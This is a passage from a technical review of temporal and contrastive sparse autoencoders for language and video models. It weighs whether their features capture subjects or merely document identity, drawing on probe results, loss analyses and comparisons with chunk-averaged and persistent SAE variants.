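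The number of features also limits what each one can encode. If the T-SAE trains on a million documents and gives each one ten active high-level features, drawn evenly from the roughly 3,300 available, then each feature fires on about 3,000 documents. The typical high-level feature therefore can't mark a single document. Combinations of ten features could still identify every document, and the documents that share a feature need not have anything meaningful in common. But the direction of a feature for an arbitrary group would do little to reconstruct activations, so the reconstruction loss should favour features that correspond to something the language model represents.

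I find this defence fairly convincing against the worry that most high-level features will only identify individual documents, but less convincing for features that track a document's source or format. Language models represent both, and a direction for legal formatting may reduce the reconstruction error on thousands of documents. The reconstruction loss rewards such a feature just as it rewards a feature for contract law.

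The T-SAE reconstructs activations about as well as the Matryoshka SAE does, so the contrastive term doesn't seem to remove much information from the full code overall. However, both explain only 75% of the variance in Gemma 2 2B's activations. A property that accounts for 0.1% of the variance could be lost completely with almost no change in the reconstruction score.

The second question is whether a researcher could read the information from a single feature. An SAE can preserve a property without giving it a feature of its own. For example, it might reconstruct the direction for "this statement is false" from small contributions by features for dates, hedging and proper names. A probe trained on all the features could still detect false statements, but someone browsing the features one at a time would not find one for them. The reconstruction loss does little to prevent this, because it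 depends only on the sum of the features' contributions.

We can also estimate how much the contrastive term penalizes a local concept. Suppose 1% of sentences are false, each sentence has 20 tokens, and one high-level feature fires throughout each false sentence, as strongly as the rest of the high-level code combined. Suppose also that the rest of the code is constant within a document and unrelated between documents. The similarity between neighbouring tokens then falls from 1 to 0.71 at the start and end of each false sentence. Under the linear approximation, this raises the contrastive loss by only about 0.0003 nats when averaged over all tokens, so the term barely penalizes the feature.

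That is milder than we might have expected from a loss that rewards persistence, but the loss could still suppress the feature indirectly. Tokens are limited to an average of about 20 active features each. If the contrastive term makes persistent features stronger and more frequent, they account for more of the active features, and a faint local feature is less likely to be among them. We can't tell from the formula whether this happens in practice, so it would have to be tested.

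### Changing the negatives or the temperature

Results from speech and sensor records suggest taking some negatives from elsewhere in the same document, to reward properties that change within it. Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 2 suggests that if all the negatives came from the same document, the high-level code would lose everything constant in it, including its subject. Using negatives from other documents as well should preserve more of that information.

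The effect of mixing in same-document negatives depends heavily on the temperature. Suppose one eighth of the 2,047 negatives come from the example's own document, and the code identifies the document but never changes within it. By the formula above, this code achieves about 80% of the maximum reduction in loss at a temperature of 1, but only 28% at 0.1. A small share of same-document negatives would therefore barely change the published loss unless the temperature were also lowered.

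Distant negatives from the same document also cause problems. If they are all at least 200 tokens away, a code for position in the text would separate them from the positive. The loss would also push apart passages that share a concept. A contract may state one obligation in its second clause and another in its ninth, and the loss would penalize the obligation feature for appearing in both.

Researchers in other fields already use negatives from the same sequence. *SiamCTC* (2026) trains a speech encoder with negatives at least a set number of steps away, so that different moments keep different codes. *The Shape of Time* (2026) trains a video-language model to distinguish a video from copies whose time order has been disturbed. Four such negatives per example gave a weak signal and sixteen gave the most stable results, while raising the temperature made performance worse. These experiments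 show that models can learn from same-sequence negatives, but neither paper tests this on an SAE.

If negatives were matched by subject, the loss would no longer reward the encoder for recording the subject. Whatever still differs between two articles on photosynthesis, including the author, the source and individual names, would become more useful for telling them apart. For a researcher who wants subject features, this would be worse than using random negatives, and matching by source would be better. Matching by subject might help a researcher find a property that cuts across subjects, such as tone, although the curly apostrophes in Wegmann and colleagues' clusters show that the encoder may learn some other stable trait instead.

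Lowering the temperature alone would also be risky, because the most similar random negatives would usually come from other documents on the same subject. The features would then have to separate those documents, and might capture less of what they have in common. With same-document negatives, lowering the temperature would instead push the features to capture variation within the document.

No published experiment appears to vary only the source of a text SAE's negatives, or only its contrastive temperature. Bhalla and colleagues varied the sizes of the two groups and the distance between the tokens in a positive pair. They also replaced the contrastive term with a penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring codes, which removes the negatives.

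The closest thing to a test is Wang and colleagues' baseline T-SAE, which uses a temperature of 0.1 and batches of 32,000 tokens, taken from chunks of 32 to 512 tokens. Every other pair in the batch serves as a negative. If the batches contain whole chunks, as the description implies, an average token has about 350 negatives from its own chunk, or about 1% of the total.

This 1% matters a great deal at a temperature of 0.1, though it would hardly matter at 1. A code that is constant within each chunk and unrelated between chunks would lower the loss from 10.4 nats to about 5.7. Any further reduction would have to come from differences between tokens in the same chunk.

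Consecutive tokens form overlapping pairs, so each token is both the second half of one pair and the first half of the next. Wang and colleagues do not exclude a token from its own negatives, which means that most tokens serve as negatives for themselves. The true partner can never be more similar to a token than the token is to itself, so the loss for that token can't fall below $\log 2$, or about 0.69 nats. The following token is also a negative, even though the preceding one is a positive.

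This baseline's loss therefore rewards something quite different from the loss Bhalla and colleagues published, so its results don't test the published loss. The two T-SAEs also differ in language model, dictionary size and reconstruction weights, so comparing them wouldn't show the effect of the temperature or the negatives. A controlled experiment would train otherwise identical T-SAEs at temperatures of 1 and 0.1, each with and without distant negatives from the same document.

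## Tests of whether temporal features track documents or subjects

Bhalla and colleagues trained T-SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and on Pythia-160m, a much smaller research model, then used probes to test what the features had learned. One probe predicts a text's subject and another predicts which text it is, so comparing them comes close to measuring whether the features track concepts or document identity.

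### Probes for subject and question number

Bhalla and colleagues used questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects such as high school European history and professional medicine. They encoded the last 20 tokens of each question and gave every token three labels. The "semantic" label is the question's subject category. The "context" label is the question's number, so it identifies which short document the token came from. The "syntactic" label is the token's part of speech, assigned by an automatic tagger.

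For each label they trained dense probes on the whole dictionary and sparse probes on the 1, 5, 10 or 20 features whose average strength differed most between one class and the rest. The T-SAE clearly beat a BatchTopK SAE and a Matryoshka SAE on both subject and question number, and roughly matched them on part of speech. The pattern held for both language models and on two other collections, Wikipedia and a set of web pages sorted by domain. Most of the gain came from the high-level group of features.

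The contrastive term made both subject and question identity easier to read. But a probe might get the subject right only because it recognises the question. That depends on how the team divided the tokens into training and test sets, which neither the paper nor its appendix describes. The question-number probe must have been tested on tokens from questions it also saw in training, because a probe can't predict a number it has never seen. If the subject probe used the same division, it could have memorised each question's subject, and a code that recorded only the question's number could score perfectly.

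The sparse probes mostly avoid this problem. Suppose biology has 100 questions, and five features each mark one of them. Together these features cover only 5% of the biology tokens, so the selection step would instead choose any feature that fires on a larger share. A five-feature probe can do well on subject only if its features fire on many questions in the category. The dense probe has thousands of features, so its subject score is weaker evidence.

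A feature that fires on many biology questions may not be tracking biology. Law questions in MMLU are mostly long case descriptions, while abstract algebra questions are short and full of symbols, so a feature for layout would also help predict the category. A stricter test would train the subject probe on exam questions and test it on encyclopedia articles about the same subjects.

### What happened when the pairs changed

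The most informative results come from retraining the Pythia T-SAE with one part of its design changed. Bhalla and colleagues measured the effects with five-feature probes on MMLU. The table gives each version's difference from the standard T-SAE:

| Change to the T-SAE | Subject | Question number | Part of speech | Roughness of high-level features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partner is a random earlier token | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 | 0.00 |
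| High-level group is 50% of the dictionary | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 | 0.00 |
| High-level group is 10% of the dictionary | −0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Plain smoothing replaces the contrastive term | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 | +0.07 |

The first three numeric columns are changes in probe accuracy. Roughness is the largest jump an active feature makes between neighbouring tokens, divided by the change in the activation and averaged over features. Lower roughness means smoother features.

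The last row favors contrastive training. With plain smoothing, which uses no negatives, subject accuracy fell by 0.07 and question-number accuracy by 0.10. If the contrastive term added only document identity, subject accuracy should have fallen much less.

However, the smoothing penalty did not make the features smoother. On Pythia, high-level features have a roughness of 0.09 in the standard T-SAE and 0.12 in the Matryoshka SAE, which has no temporal term. The smoothed version is 0.07 rougher than the standard T-SAE, at about 0.16. The loss of subject accuracy therefore can't be attributed to the missing negatives alone, and a penalty with a different weight might have done better. The T-SAE also outperformed the Matryoshka SAE, which is a cleaner comparison for the contrastive term as a whole.

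The first row supports the opposite conclusion. Here the partner was a random token fewer than 25 places back, instead of the token immediately before. Two tokens that far apart rarely belong to the same phrase, so they mostly share whatever stays constant along the passage, which gives the loss a stronger same-document signal. This change made the question's number much easier to read but not its subject. Enlarging the high-level group, which applies the contrastive term to more of the dictionary, had a similar effect, with gains of 0.09 on question number and 0.02 on subject.

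This result has possible explanations other than the extra signal going into arbitrary identity. One is that subject accuracy was already as high as it could go, but the second row shows that it could still rise a little. Another is that steadier features help the question-number probe more, because it learns each class from fewer than 20 tokens, while the subject probe can average over many questions. This may explain part of the result, although random pairing left the measured roughness unchanged.

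The third explanation is harder to dismiss. A question on cell division and a question on food webs share the category "biology" but have different question numbers. A feature for cell division would raise the question-number score and barely change the category score, even though it would be the kind of concept a researcher wants. MMLU's labels are too coarse for us to distinguish such a feature from one that responds to a stray name in the question. To do that, we would need several questions on cell division, with some left out of the probe's training for testing.

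The probes also covered only the last 20 tokens of each question, and the random pairing compared tokens over about the same span. Training with that pairing was close to training directly for the question-number test, so its gain on that test may overstate the gain it would show across a whole article.

Both readings can be true, because adding the contrastive term helped with both subject and document identity, while strengthening the same-document signal further helped only with identity, at least by MMLU's labels. The results come from one small model and the table has no error bars, so the −0.02 on subject is best taken as no change. The larger fall of 0.10 on part of speech shows that the extra signal displaced information about individual tokens. None of these probes measured a property that lasts for one sentence, which would fall between part of speech and subject.

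### Reconstruction, explanations and feature names

Contrastive training only slightly worsened the text SAEs' reconstruction. On Pythia, the T-SAE explained 94% of the variance, compared with 95% for the two other SAEs, and the gap on Gemma was no larger.

On Gemma, the T-SAE's code as a whole was no steadier than the BatchTopK SAE's, with a roughness of 0.13 for both full dictionaries. The T-SAE's high-level group scored 0.10 and its low-level group 0.15, while the Matryoshka SAE's inner group scored 0.15 and its outer group 0.12. The contrastive term seems to have sorted lasting and brief features into different groups more than it made features last longer overall.

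Bhalla and colleagues also scored automatic descriptions of the features with a detection test, using Llama 3.3 70B as both explainer and scorer. On Gemma, all three SAEs scored 0.83. On Pythia, the T-SAE scored 0.81, the Matryoshka SAE 0.83 and the BatchTopK SAE 0.85, differences much smaller than the spread between individual features. If a large share of the T-SAE's features had marked arbitrary sets of documents, no description could have predicted where they fire, and the score should have dropped. But the score covers the whole dictionary, and the contrastive term is applied to only 20% of it. A feature that tracks a website's layout rather than its subject can also score well, because it can be described accurately.

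It can be hard to tell whether the features in the paper's steering experiment track a subject or a source. Bhalla and colleagues strengthened about 30 features one at a time, including "medical case reports", "court case citations" and "patent descriptions", and graded the text Gemma wrote. The T-SAE's training corpus, the Pile, has large sections of medical papers, court opinions and patents, so each of these features could represent a subject, a kind of document or a part of the corpus. With the medical feature strengthened, Gemma continued the words "We find" with a case report about a 40-year-old man with kidney failure, which matches the feature in both subject and format. The Matryoshka SAE has similar features, so the contrastive term isn't needed to produce them.

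Steering with these particular features produced varied, on-topic text, which is evidence against their marking individual documents. On average, the T-SAE's features also balanced relevance and coherence better than those of two Matryoshka SAEs. However, the team looked for features with counterparts in all three SAEs, which favours features with a clear meaning.

The published list of these features also shows that the high-level and low-level groups only loosely separate subjects from other features. The high-level group occupies roughly the first 3,300 places in the dictionary. "Vaccines" (number 10,213) and "metastasis and related disease concepts" (number 13,380) are therefore in the low-level group, while "Words related to Colorado or colon" (number 2,322), apparently a feature for a string of letters, is in the high-level group.

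### Texts that change subject partway

In the text that joined a biology question, Darwin's letter and the *Animal Farm* article, the eight most active T-SAE features mostly switched at the joins, but within the opening biology question they also rose and fell with each answer option. A second text joined Newton's *Principia*, a genetics question and the *Bhagavad Gita*. A T-SAE feature labelled "Worship and spiritual practices" became active in the *Gita*, while the Matryoshka SAE's most active features were active in all three parts without distinguishing them.

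The language model read each joined text as a single document, so a feature encoding that document's identity would have stayed the same throughout. The most active features switched, which rules this out for them. The switching doesn't show whether they track subject or source, because most of the joins change both. Darwin's letter and the *Animal Farm* article differ in century, genre and website as well as in topic, and one feature active on the article had the label "Historical literature and academic writing", which describes a kind of text. The first and last parts allow a better comparison because both are MMLU questions, one on a herbicide and one on abelian groups. A feature active on both but not in between would probably be tracking the exam format.

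Some features kept firing in later parts, which Bhalla and colleagues tentatively attribute to the language model retaining earlier context. Running a later part on its own would test this, since a feature that still fired would be responding to something both parts share, such as formal prose.

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory*, ran a similar test in which the scene changes but the kind of text stays much the same. Each of their six prompts changes scene abruptly, such as from a soccer goal to a rainstorm and then a library. Their method, RET, compresses the activations so far into 128 numbers and learns to predict the next set of 128. They trained a T-SAE on Pythia-160m for comparison.

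They scored how sharply the codes of different scenes separate at the boundaries. On average the T-SAE's high-level codes scored 0.11 and RET 0.64. The three prompts with individual results show where the T-SAE stands among simpler methods:

| Scenes | Ordinary SAE | T-SAE | Average of the last four activations | RET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soccer goal, rainstorm, library | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.66 |
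| Baking, fire alarm, fire truck | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.68 |
| Hiking, hidden cave, treasure | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.65 |

The contrastive term helped the T-SAE follow the scene, but less than averaging four activations did. The codes for the word "and" also tended to resemble one another across scenes more than they resembled the codes around them, though this varied a lot between prompts. These results look much weaker than the sharp switches in Bhalla and colleagues' plots, partly because the plots show only the eight most active features, while the boundary score uses the whole high-level code. The texts joined in those plots also differed from one another in many more ways than the scenes did.

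### Steps of reasoning within one document

A solution to a maths problem is a single document on a single subject, but writing one involves several phases, such as setting up the problem, rearranging formulas and checking the answer. Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained another T-SAE on solutions written by GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They sorted the high-level codes into 12 groups and looked at how long each group lasted in one solution.

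The T-SAE's groups lasted 4.6 tokens on average, compared with 2.2 to 2.6 for an ordinary SAE and the raw activations, and 7.3 for RET. Only some of the T-SAE's groups corresponded to phases of the reasoning, such as delivering the answer. Others corresponded to types of token, such as signs and lists of numbers, and the two kinds alternated within a single stretch of algebra. Individual features were less stable than the groups. The T-SAE's most active high-level feature changed at 63 of every 100 tokens, compared with 58 for the ordinary SAE.

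Ustaomeroglu and Qu, who invented a competing method, analysed only one solution and judged the phase boundaries partly by RET's own groups. More than half of this T-SAE's features never fired, although nearly all the high-level ones did. They were careful with the baseline, though. Their code exactly reproduced the outputs of the released Gemma T-SAE. They also tried both the contrastive weight of 0.1 that is the default in the released training code and the weight of 1 given in the T-SAE paper, and kept the latter because it worked better.

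The 63 changes in the leading feature are hard to explain whether a T-SAE's code records the document or its subject, since in both cases that feature should have stayed the same for the whole solution. The lasting features may be weaker ones that stay active while the strongest feature changes. The contrastive loss compares whole codes, so a steady set of weaker features would partly satisfy it.

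The T-SAE did better in a test on 100 solutions. One language model described the course of the reasoning from the text, and another described it from the codes alone, summarised over windows of 50 tokens. Five judge models rated from 1 to 10 how well the two descriptions agreed. RET averaged 5.74, the T-SAE's most active features 4.86, its groups 4.09 and the ordinary SAE 3.52. The second model could have learned little about how the reasoning progressed from a code that recorded only document-constant variables. So over 50 tokens, the T-SAE's most active feature carries information that varies within a document, even though it changes from one token to the next.

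*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* also describes local features. In a T-SAE trained on another maths model, one feature fires on the phrase that introduces the final answer, another on "we can write" before a new equation, and a third on verbs such as "test" and "using". These features recur from problem to problem, so they don't identify documents. But they came from a search for features that respond to reasoning words, so they don't show how common such features are in the dictionary.

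### Clips and actions in video

Dokme and Vishwanath extended the T-SAE to video, where a clip takes the place of a document. Their main experiments use DINOv2, an image model that divides each frame into 256 patches and computes an activation for each. A positive pair consists of two patches at the same position in consecutive frames. Every other patch in the batch is a negative, including patches from the same clip.

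The temperature is 0.1, and with eight clips per batch, about one negative in eight comes from the example's own clip. If the loss uses every pair of patches in the batch, a code that only identified the clip would achieve about 22% of the possible reduction in loss, by the formula used earlier for text. This loss therefore rewards encoding only document identity much less than the published text loss does.

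The clips come from Something-Something v2, a collection of short videos with 174 action labels such as "Pushing [something] from left to right". The table shows results for 10,000 clips. Coherence is the correlation between a feature's strengths in consecutive frames.

| Representation | Variance explained | Coherence | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Ordinary SAE | 45.4% | 0.277 | 19.1% |
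| Ordinary SAE, codes smoothed over time afterwards | – | 0.280 | 7.1% |
| Contrastive SAE | 32.0% | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Contrastive SAE with Matryoshka groups | 33.4% | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| The same, tuned for coherence | 28.1% | 0.462 | 20.0% |

An action label stays the same throughout a clip, but so do the room, the objects and the lighting. The action probe's accuracy can therefore separate concept from clip identity only if the test clips were not used in training. Dokme and Vishwanath report an 80/20 split without saying what they split, but the low accuracies suggest that they kept clips whole. If patches from one clip had been in both the training and test sets, the probe could have used clip identity to score far above 20%. The 1.1-point gain over the ordinary SAE therefore probably reflects something that recurs across clips. The gain is small, but larger than the variation of up to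 0.3 points between training runs. The best setting, which also pairs neighbouring patches within a frame, reached 21.3%. The paper's headline gain of 3.9 points is this setting's improvement over the raw activations, and the ordinary SAE accounts for 1.7 of those points.

The setting gives few clues about the action in this collection, because people perform the same action with many different objects. In Kinetics-400, the study's second collection, actions often happen in a typical place, so a feature for swimming pools would help identify some of them. On Kinetics-400, the ordinary SAE scored 28.3% and the contrastive SAE 30.5%, both below the 33.3% for raw activations. The contrastive SAE's gain over the ordinary one could come from features for places as easily as from features for actions.

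Action purity tests individual features by counting how many of the eight clips that most activate a feature share the most common action. Over the top 50 features, the average was 1.36 for the ordinary SAE, 1.60 for the contrastive one and 1.74 for a version that pairs patches mainly within a frame. Eight clips chosen at random would score about 1.15 if all the actions were equally common. Contrastive training made the features more specific to actions, but a typical feature's top clips still showed almost as many actions as there were clips.

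Two other comparisons across clips show no benefit from the contrastive objective. When CLIP, a separate image model, was used to measure the similarity of each feature's top clips, the ordinary SAE scored 0.681 and the contrastive one 0.671. In a search task that matched action descriptions to unseen clips, the right description came first 13.0% of the time with the ordinary SAE and 13.1% with the contrastive one. Coherence can't distinguish a concept from clip identity, because a feature that fired on every frame of one clip and nowhere else would be perfectly coherent.

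The contrastive term also harmed reconstruction far more in video than in text. It cut explained variance from 45.4% to 32.0%, whereas the text T-SAE lost at most one percentage point. The low temperature may be one reason. Another is that the basic video version applies the contrastive term to the whole dictionary, leaving no low-level group to capture what the other features miss. Raising the contrastive weight increased coherence but worsened reconstruction.

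All these figures come from DINOv2's last layer. At layer 7, in the middle of the network, contrastive training reduced action accuracy from 11.3% to 2.4%. This looks like feature suppression, but the study didn't probe the same codes for clip identity, which would help explain the drop. If a probe could still identify the clip easily, training had probably satisfied the loss with some detail that stays constant within each clip instead of the action. If the clip had also become hard to identify, training had gone wrong at that layer. Contrastive training had little effect at any layer of VideoMAE, the other model tested, which had originally learned from video.

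## Using document continuity without negative examples

The T-SAE's loss pulls together tokens from the same document and pushes them away from tokens of other documents. Either half could produce features that track the document. The smoothing variant that Bhalla and colleagues tried had no negative examples, but it failed to make the features smoother, so its results don't show which half matters. Four other kinds of SAE use the continuity of text without negative examples. They don't collapse to a constant code, because each has to reproduce the language model's activations, which the SAE cannot change.

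### What a prediction loss rewards

The Cross-Chunk SAE of Wang and colleagues isolates the effect of pairing best. It takes two adjacent chunks of a document, A and B, each 32 to 512 tokens long. The language model reads each chunk separately, so attention cannot carry information from one to the other. Averaging the activations over each chunk gives $\boldsymbol{\mu}_A$ and $\boldsymbol{\mu}_B$, and the SAE learns to predict each average from the other:

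$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A)-\boldsymbol{\mu}_B\|^2 + \|\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_B)-\boldsymbol{\mu}_A\|^2\Big]$$

Here $\hat{\mathbf{y}}$ is the SAE's output, and the formula omits a scaling factor and the usual auxiliary term. A second version, Mean-Chunk, uses no pairs and reconstructs its input chunk with the loss $\|\hat{\mathbf{y}}(\boldsymbol{\mu}_A)-\boldsymbol{\mu}_A\|^2$. In Joint-Chunk, the whole dictionary reconstructs A, the first half also predicts B, and a weight $\alpha$ sets how much the prediction counts.

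A small model shows how these losses differ. Let one direction of the average activation be the sum of a part that stays the same throughout the document, with variance $\sigma_c^2$, and a part that varies independently from chunk to chunk, with variance $\sigma_v^2$. By encoding this direction, Mean-Chunk can lower its loss by $\sigma_c^2+\sigma_v^2$. Cross-Chunk can lower its loss by at most

$$\frac{\sigma_c^4}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_v^2}$$

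which is the variance that the best linear prediction explains. A property that never changes within a document earns the full reward under both losses. A property that is unrelated from one chunk to the next earns nothing under Cross-Chunk. Pairing by document therefore favours document-constant variables even without negatives, and it makes no distinction between subject, source, format and language.

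If a code already records the subject, also recording the source lowers the published T-SAE loss by almost nothing. With a squared-error prediction loss, the reductions add. If subject accounts for 4 units of variance and source for 2 in another direction, encoding both lowers the loss by 6, although they still compete for a limited number of active features. The borrower's name in the mortgage contract might account for 0.01 units, so encoding it would lower the prediction loss by 0.01 at most. Encoding the name can lower a low-temperature contrastive loss much more, because it separates the contract from every other document.

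Wang and colleagues also measured how well one chunk predicts its neighbour in Qwen3.5-9B-Base, an open-weight language model. Given one chunk's average, a network with no sparsity constraint explained 67.7% of the variance in the neighbouring chunk's average. In the small model, this implies that neighbouring chunks share between 68% and 82% of the variance, depending on how evenly the shared part is spread over directions. So most of what Mean-Chunk reconstructs also lasts beyond the chunk, even though its loss doesn't use neighbouring chunks.

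### Retrieving the document and recognising the reasoning

Wang and colleagues trained all their SAEs on the same billion tokens, with 65,536 features each, and compared them on a retrieval task. The task is to match one chunk of a document to another chunk of the same document among 749 candidates of equal length, 748 of which come from other documents. The two matching chunks have few words in common. Cross-Chunk ranked the correct chunk in its top five 77.0% of the time. The T-SAE did so 64.1% of the time, the best result for an SAE that encodes single tokens.

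This task rewards document identity, since a perfect identity code would score 100%. A code that recorded only which of 100 equally common subjects a text has would score about 64%, and one that also recorded which of ten equally common formats it has would score close to 100%. The 13-point gap therefore doesn't show which lasting properties Cross-Chunk captures better. The task also closely resembles Cross-Chunk's training. The T-SAE's score uses its whole code, although the contrastive term applied to only a fifth of its dictionary.

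A test on scientific papers is more informative about subject, because all the papers come from arXiv and have similar formats. Wang and colleagues assigned each recent paper to one of eight fields by a vote of the ten older papers with the most similar codes. Cross-Chunk was right 77.4% of the time, an ordinary BatchTopK SAE 74.5%, the T-SAE 74.4% and Mean-Chunk 73.6%. Cross-Chunk's lead over the T-SAE shrinks from 13 points to three. The two scales aren't directly comparable, and a code might capture that a text is about volcanoes without being any better at separating physics from economics. Still, Bhalla and colleagues found a similar pattern when they paired more distant tokens in the T-SAE, which made it better at identifying exam questions but not their subjects.

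Document identity does not help in the study's reasoning test, which covers five patterns of reasoning, including backtracking (revising a plan after an obstacle). A language model wrote passages containing each pattern, and for each pattern Wang and colleagues chose the feature in each SAE that best identified it. They set the feature's threshold so that it fired on at most 5% of ordinary texts. The language model then rewrote the held-out passages in two ways. One version kept the reasoning and the broad topic but dropped cue words such as "wait". The other kept the topic, the setting and the cue words but removed the reasoning. A feature for subject or format would respond to both versions alike.

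Mean-Chunk's feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cue words. The features from BatchTopK and the T-SAE detected under 5%, no more than the rate allowed on unrelated text. But the test is especially hard for these two SAEs, because the rewriting removed the words on which their chosen features had fired and added those words to passages without backtracking. The same was not done for the chunk-level features. Wang and colleagues defend this choice on the grounds that real passages often lack cue words, which is fair, but the size of the gap still depends partly on how they built the test.

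Their combined score averages the detection rate on passages without cue words and the rejection rate on passages without the reasoning, over all five patterns. A feature that never fired would score 50%. BatchTopK scored 46.6% and the T-SAE 25.9%, while Joint-Chunk scored between 59.2% and 64.0% at three settings of $\alpha$. Yet the T-SAE had the highest detection rate on the original, unrewritten passages. Its features had evidently learned words that accompany reasoning.

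The variant trained on pairs is better at finding the document, while the variant trained without pairs is better at recognising backtracking. The small model predicts this split, because only Mean-Chunk's loss rewards encoding something that occurs in only one chunk. Joint-Chunk gives some further support, since raising the weight on predicting the neighbour lowered detection of the original reasoning passages but changed retrieval less. This suggests that pairing by document pulls features towards the document even without negatives.

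Averaging doesn't protect brief properties either. The reasoning in these passages runs over at least two chunks of 128 tokens, whereas a false sentence may last only 20 tokens. Such a sentence keeps 63% of its strength when averaged over a 32-token chunk, but 4% over a 512-token chunk. Squared error depends on the square of the strength, so the reward for encoding the sentence falls from 39% of its original value to 0.15%.

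Wang and colleagues also estimated how many features represent recurring concepts. They drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. For each feature, they showed a language model ten passages from different documents that strongly activated it. A feature passed if at least six passages shared a meaning that no surface rule could explain. The pass rate was 34.8% for Mean-Chunk, 17.2% for BatchTopK and 16.8% for the T-SAE. Features that mark a single document cannot pass, so averaging seems to have produced more concepts, while the contrastive term made little difference overall. However, the T-SAE sample came from its whole dictionary, so its high-level group alone might have a higher pass rate. This T-SAE's loss also differs from the published one.

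### Features with their own memory

Persistent SAEs make no pairs and compute no averages over fixed spans. Luo and colleagues give each feature a running state $h_j$, which at every token moves part of the way from its previous value towards the feature's current activation:

$$h_{j,t} = h_{j,t-1} + (1-\lambda_j)\,\big(a_{j,t} - h_{j,t-1}\big)$$

A $\lambda_j$ near 1 makes the state change slowly. The activation $a_{j,t}$ is sparse, as in an ordinary SAE, but the decoder takes the state $\mathbf{h}_t$ as input. Training minimises $\|\mathbf{x}_t-(\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}\mathbf{h}_t+\mathbf{b})\|^2$ and learns a separate $\lambda_j$ for each feature. This value will be high for a botany feature if carrying it forward helps reconstruct the next activations, and low for a plural-noun feature if doing so only adds error.

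Most of the learned memories are very short. On Pythia-160M the median $\lambda$ is about 0.13, and 95% of features have a $\lambda$ below about 0.45, so they lose more than half their state after one token. A cosmology feature that Luo and colleagues selected from Gemma's slowest has a $\lambda$ of 0.918 and loses half its state in eight tokens. Such a feature has to keep firing to stay active through a whole document, which it can do because the language model itself carries context forward. Larger models learn longer memories, with the median rising to 0.338 for Pythia-12B.

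Luo and colleagues had first checked whether ordinary SAE features persist. They measured how long activations kept pointing along a feature's direction after the feature fired, both in real documents and in shuffled ones, where each sentence's neighbours come from other documents. The signal faded as a power of the distance, with an exponent of about 0.32 in real documents and about 0.9 in shuffled ones. At these rates, 21% of the signal present one token after firing remains after 128 tokens in a real document, compared with about 1% in shuffled text.

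So ordinary SAEs already learn directions that track something that persists beyond the sentence, even without a temporal loss. The control doesn't show what that is, because the shuffled sentences differ in subject, source and style all at once. The persistent information also improves reconstruction only slightly. Adding the previous token's feature activations to the output of a BatchTopK SAE removed 0.89% of the remaining error on Pythia and about 0.4% on Gemma, while activations from shuffled text removed none. The small gain may explain why most features learn to retain information so briefly.

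To test for subject information, the team joined segments of MMLU questions from different subjects and trained a linear probe to predict the current subject at each token. They held out whole source documents from training so that the probe could not succeed by memorising questions. On Gemma, the probe scored 0.80 using the slowest 1% of features and 0.83 using the full dictionary, where 0.5 is chance. It did substantially worse with the same number of T-SAE features, even when they came from the T-SAE's high-level group. The T-SAE does not rank the roughly 3,300 features in that group, so the comparison was between the 164 slowest features and 164 drawn from the group at random.

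The state also has an advantage that has little to do with which features the SAE learned, because it summarises many tokens while a T-SAE code describes one. Luo and colleagues took an ordinary BatchTopK SAE and averaged its codes over recent tokens, with $\lambda = 0.9$ for every feature. This was enough to make the subject easy to decode. The full dictionary scored 0.91 on subject, well above the Persistent SAE, although its reconstruction became very poor. The Persistent SAE's contribution is to concentrate the subject information in fewer features, since a random 1% of the averaged features scored just 0.64.

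Another of their experiments comes closer to separating subject from document identity. They followed a 256-token segment with a new document that either continued the segment's subject or changed it. For each feature active in the segment, they looked at its "partners", the eight features that most often fire near it in other text. The partners were more active when the subject continued, and the difference lasted up to 256 tokens into the new document. The feature itself showed a smaller difference, and randomly chosen features with similar firing rates and memories showed none.

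Both continuations begin a new document, so a code for the old document's identity could not produce this difference. All the texts are exam questions, so their source can't explain it either. Layout remains a possible explanation, as it was for the earlier MMLU probes. This result is the best evidence from these methods that groups of features follow a subject from one document to another, but Luo and colleagues ran the test only on their own SAE, so we don't know whether a T-SAE would give the same result.

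### Separating the average from the remainder

In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) apply the Mean-Chunk idea to conversations. They train an SAE to reconstruct the average activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$ over a turn (one message from the user or the assistant) by minimising $\|\bar{\mathbf{x}}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\bar{\mathbf{x}})\|^2$. They compare averaging to a low-pass filter, which keeps the slow part of a signal and cancels the fast part.

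One of their designs makes the separation explicit by writing each activation as

$$\mathbf{x}_t = \bar{\mathbf{x}} + (\mathbf{x}_t - \bar{\mathbf{x}})$$

and training one SAE on the average and another on the remainder. If the language model represents the format of a turn by adding the same vector at every token, that vector goes entirely into the average and disappears from the remainder. The second SAE then can't learn a feature for it, which would suit a researcher who wants to exclude document-constant variables.

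The drawback is that a local concept can be split between the average and the remainder. Suppose falsehood adds a vector $\mathbf{d}$ to the activations of false sentences. If a tenth of a turn is false, the average contains $0.1\,\mathbf{d}$, and the remainder contains $0.9\,\mathbf{d}$ in the false part and $-0.1\,\mathbf{d}$ everywhere else. If the whole turn is false, the average contains $\mathbf{d}$ and the remainder contains none of it. A researcher looking for falsehood would have to search both dictionaries. Der and colleagues preferred a nested design for other reasons. In that design, part of a single dictionary reconstructs the average and the whole dictionary reconstructs each token. It reconstructed tokens better and let them trace how features affect one another.

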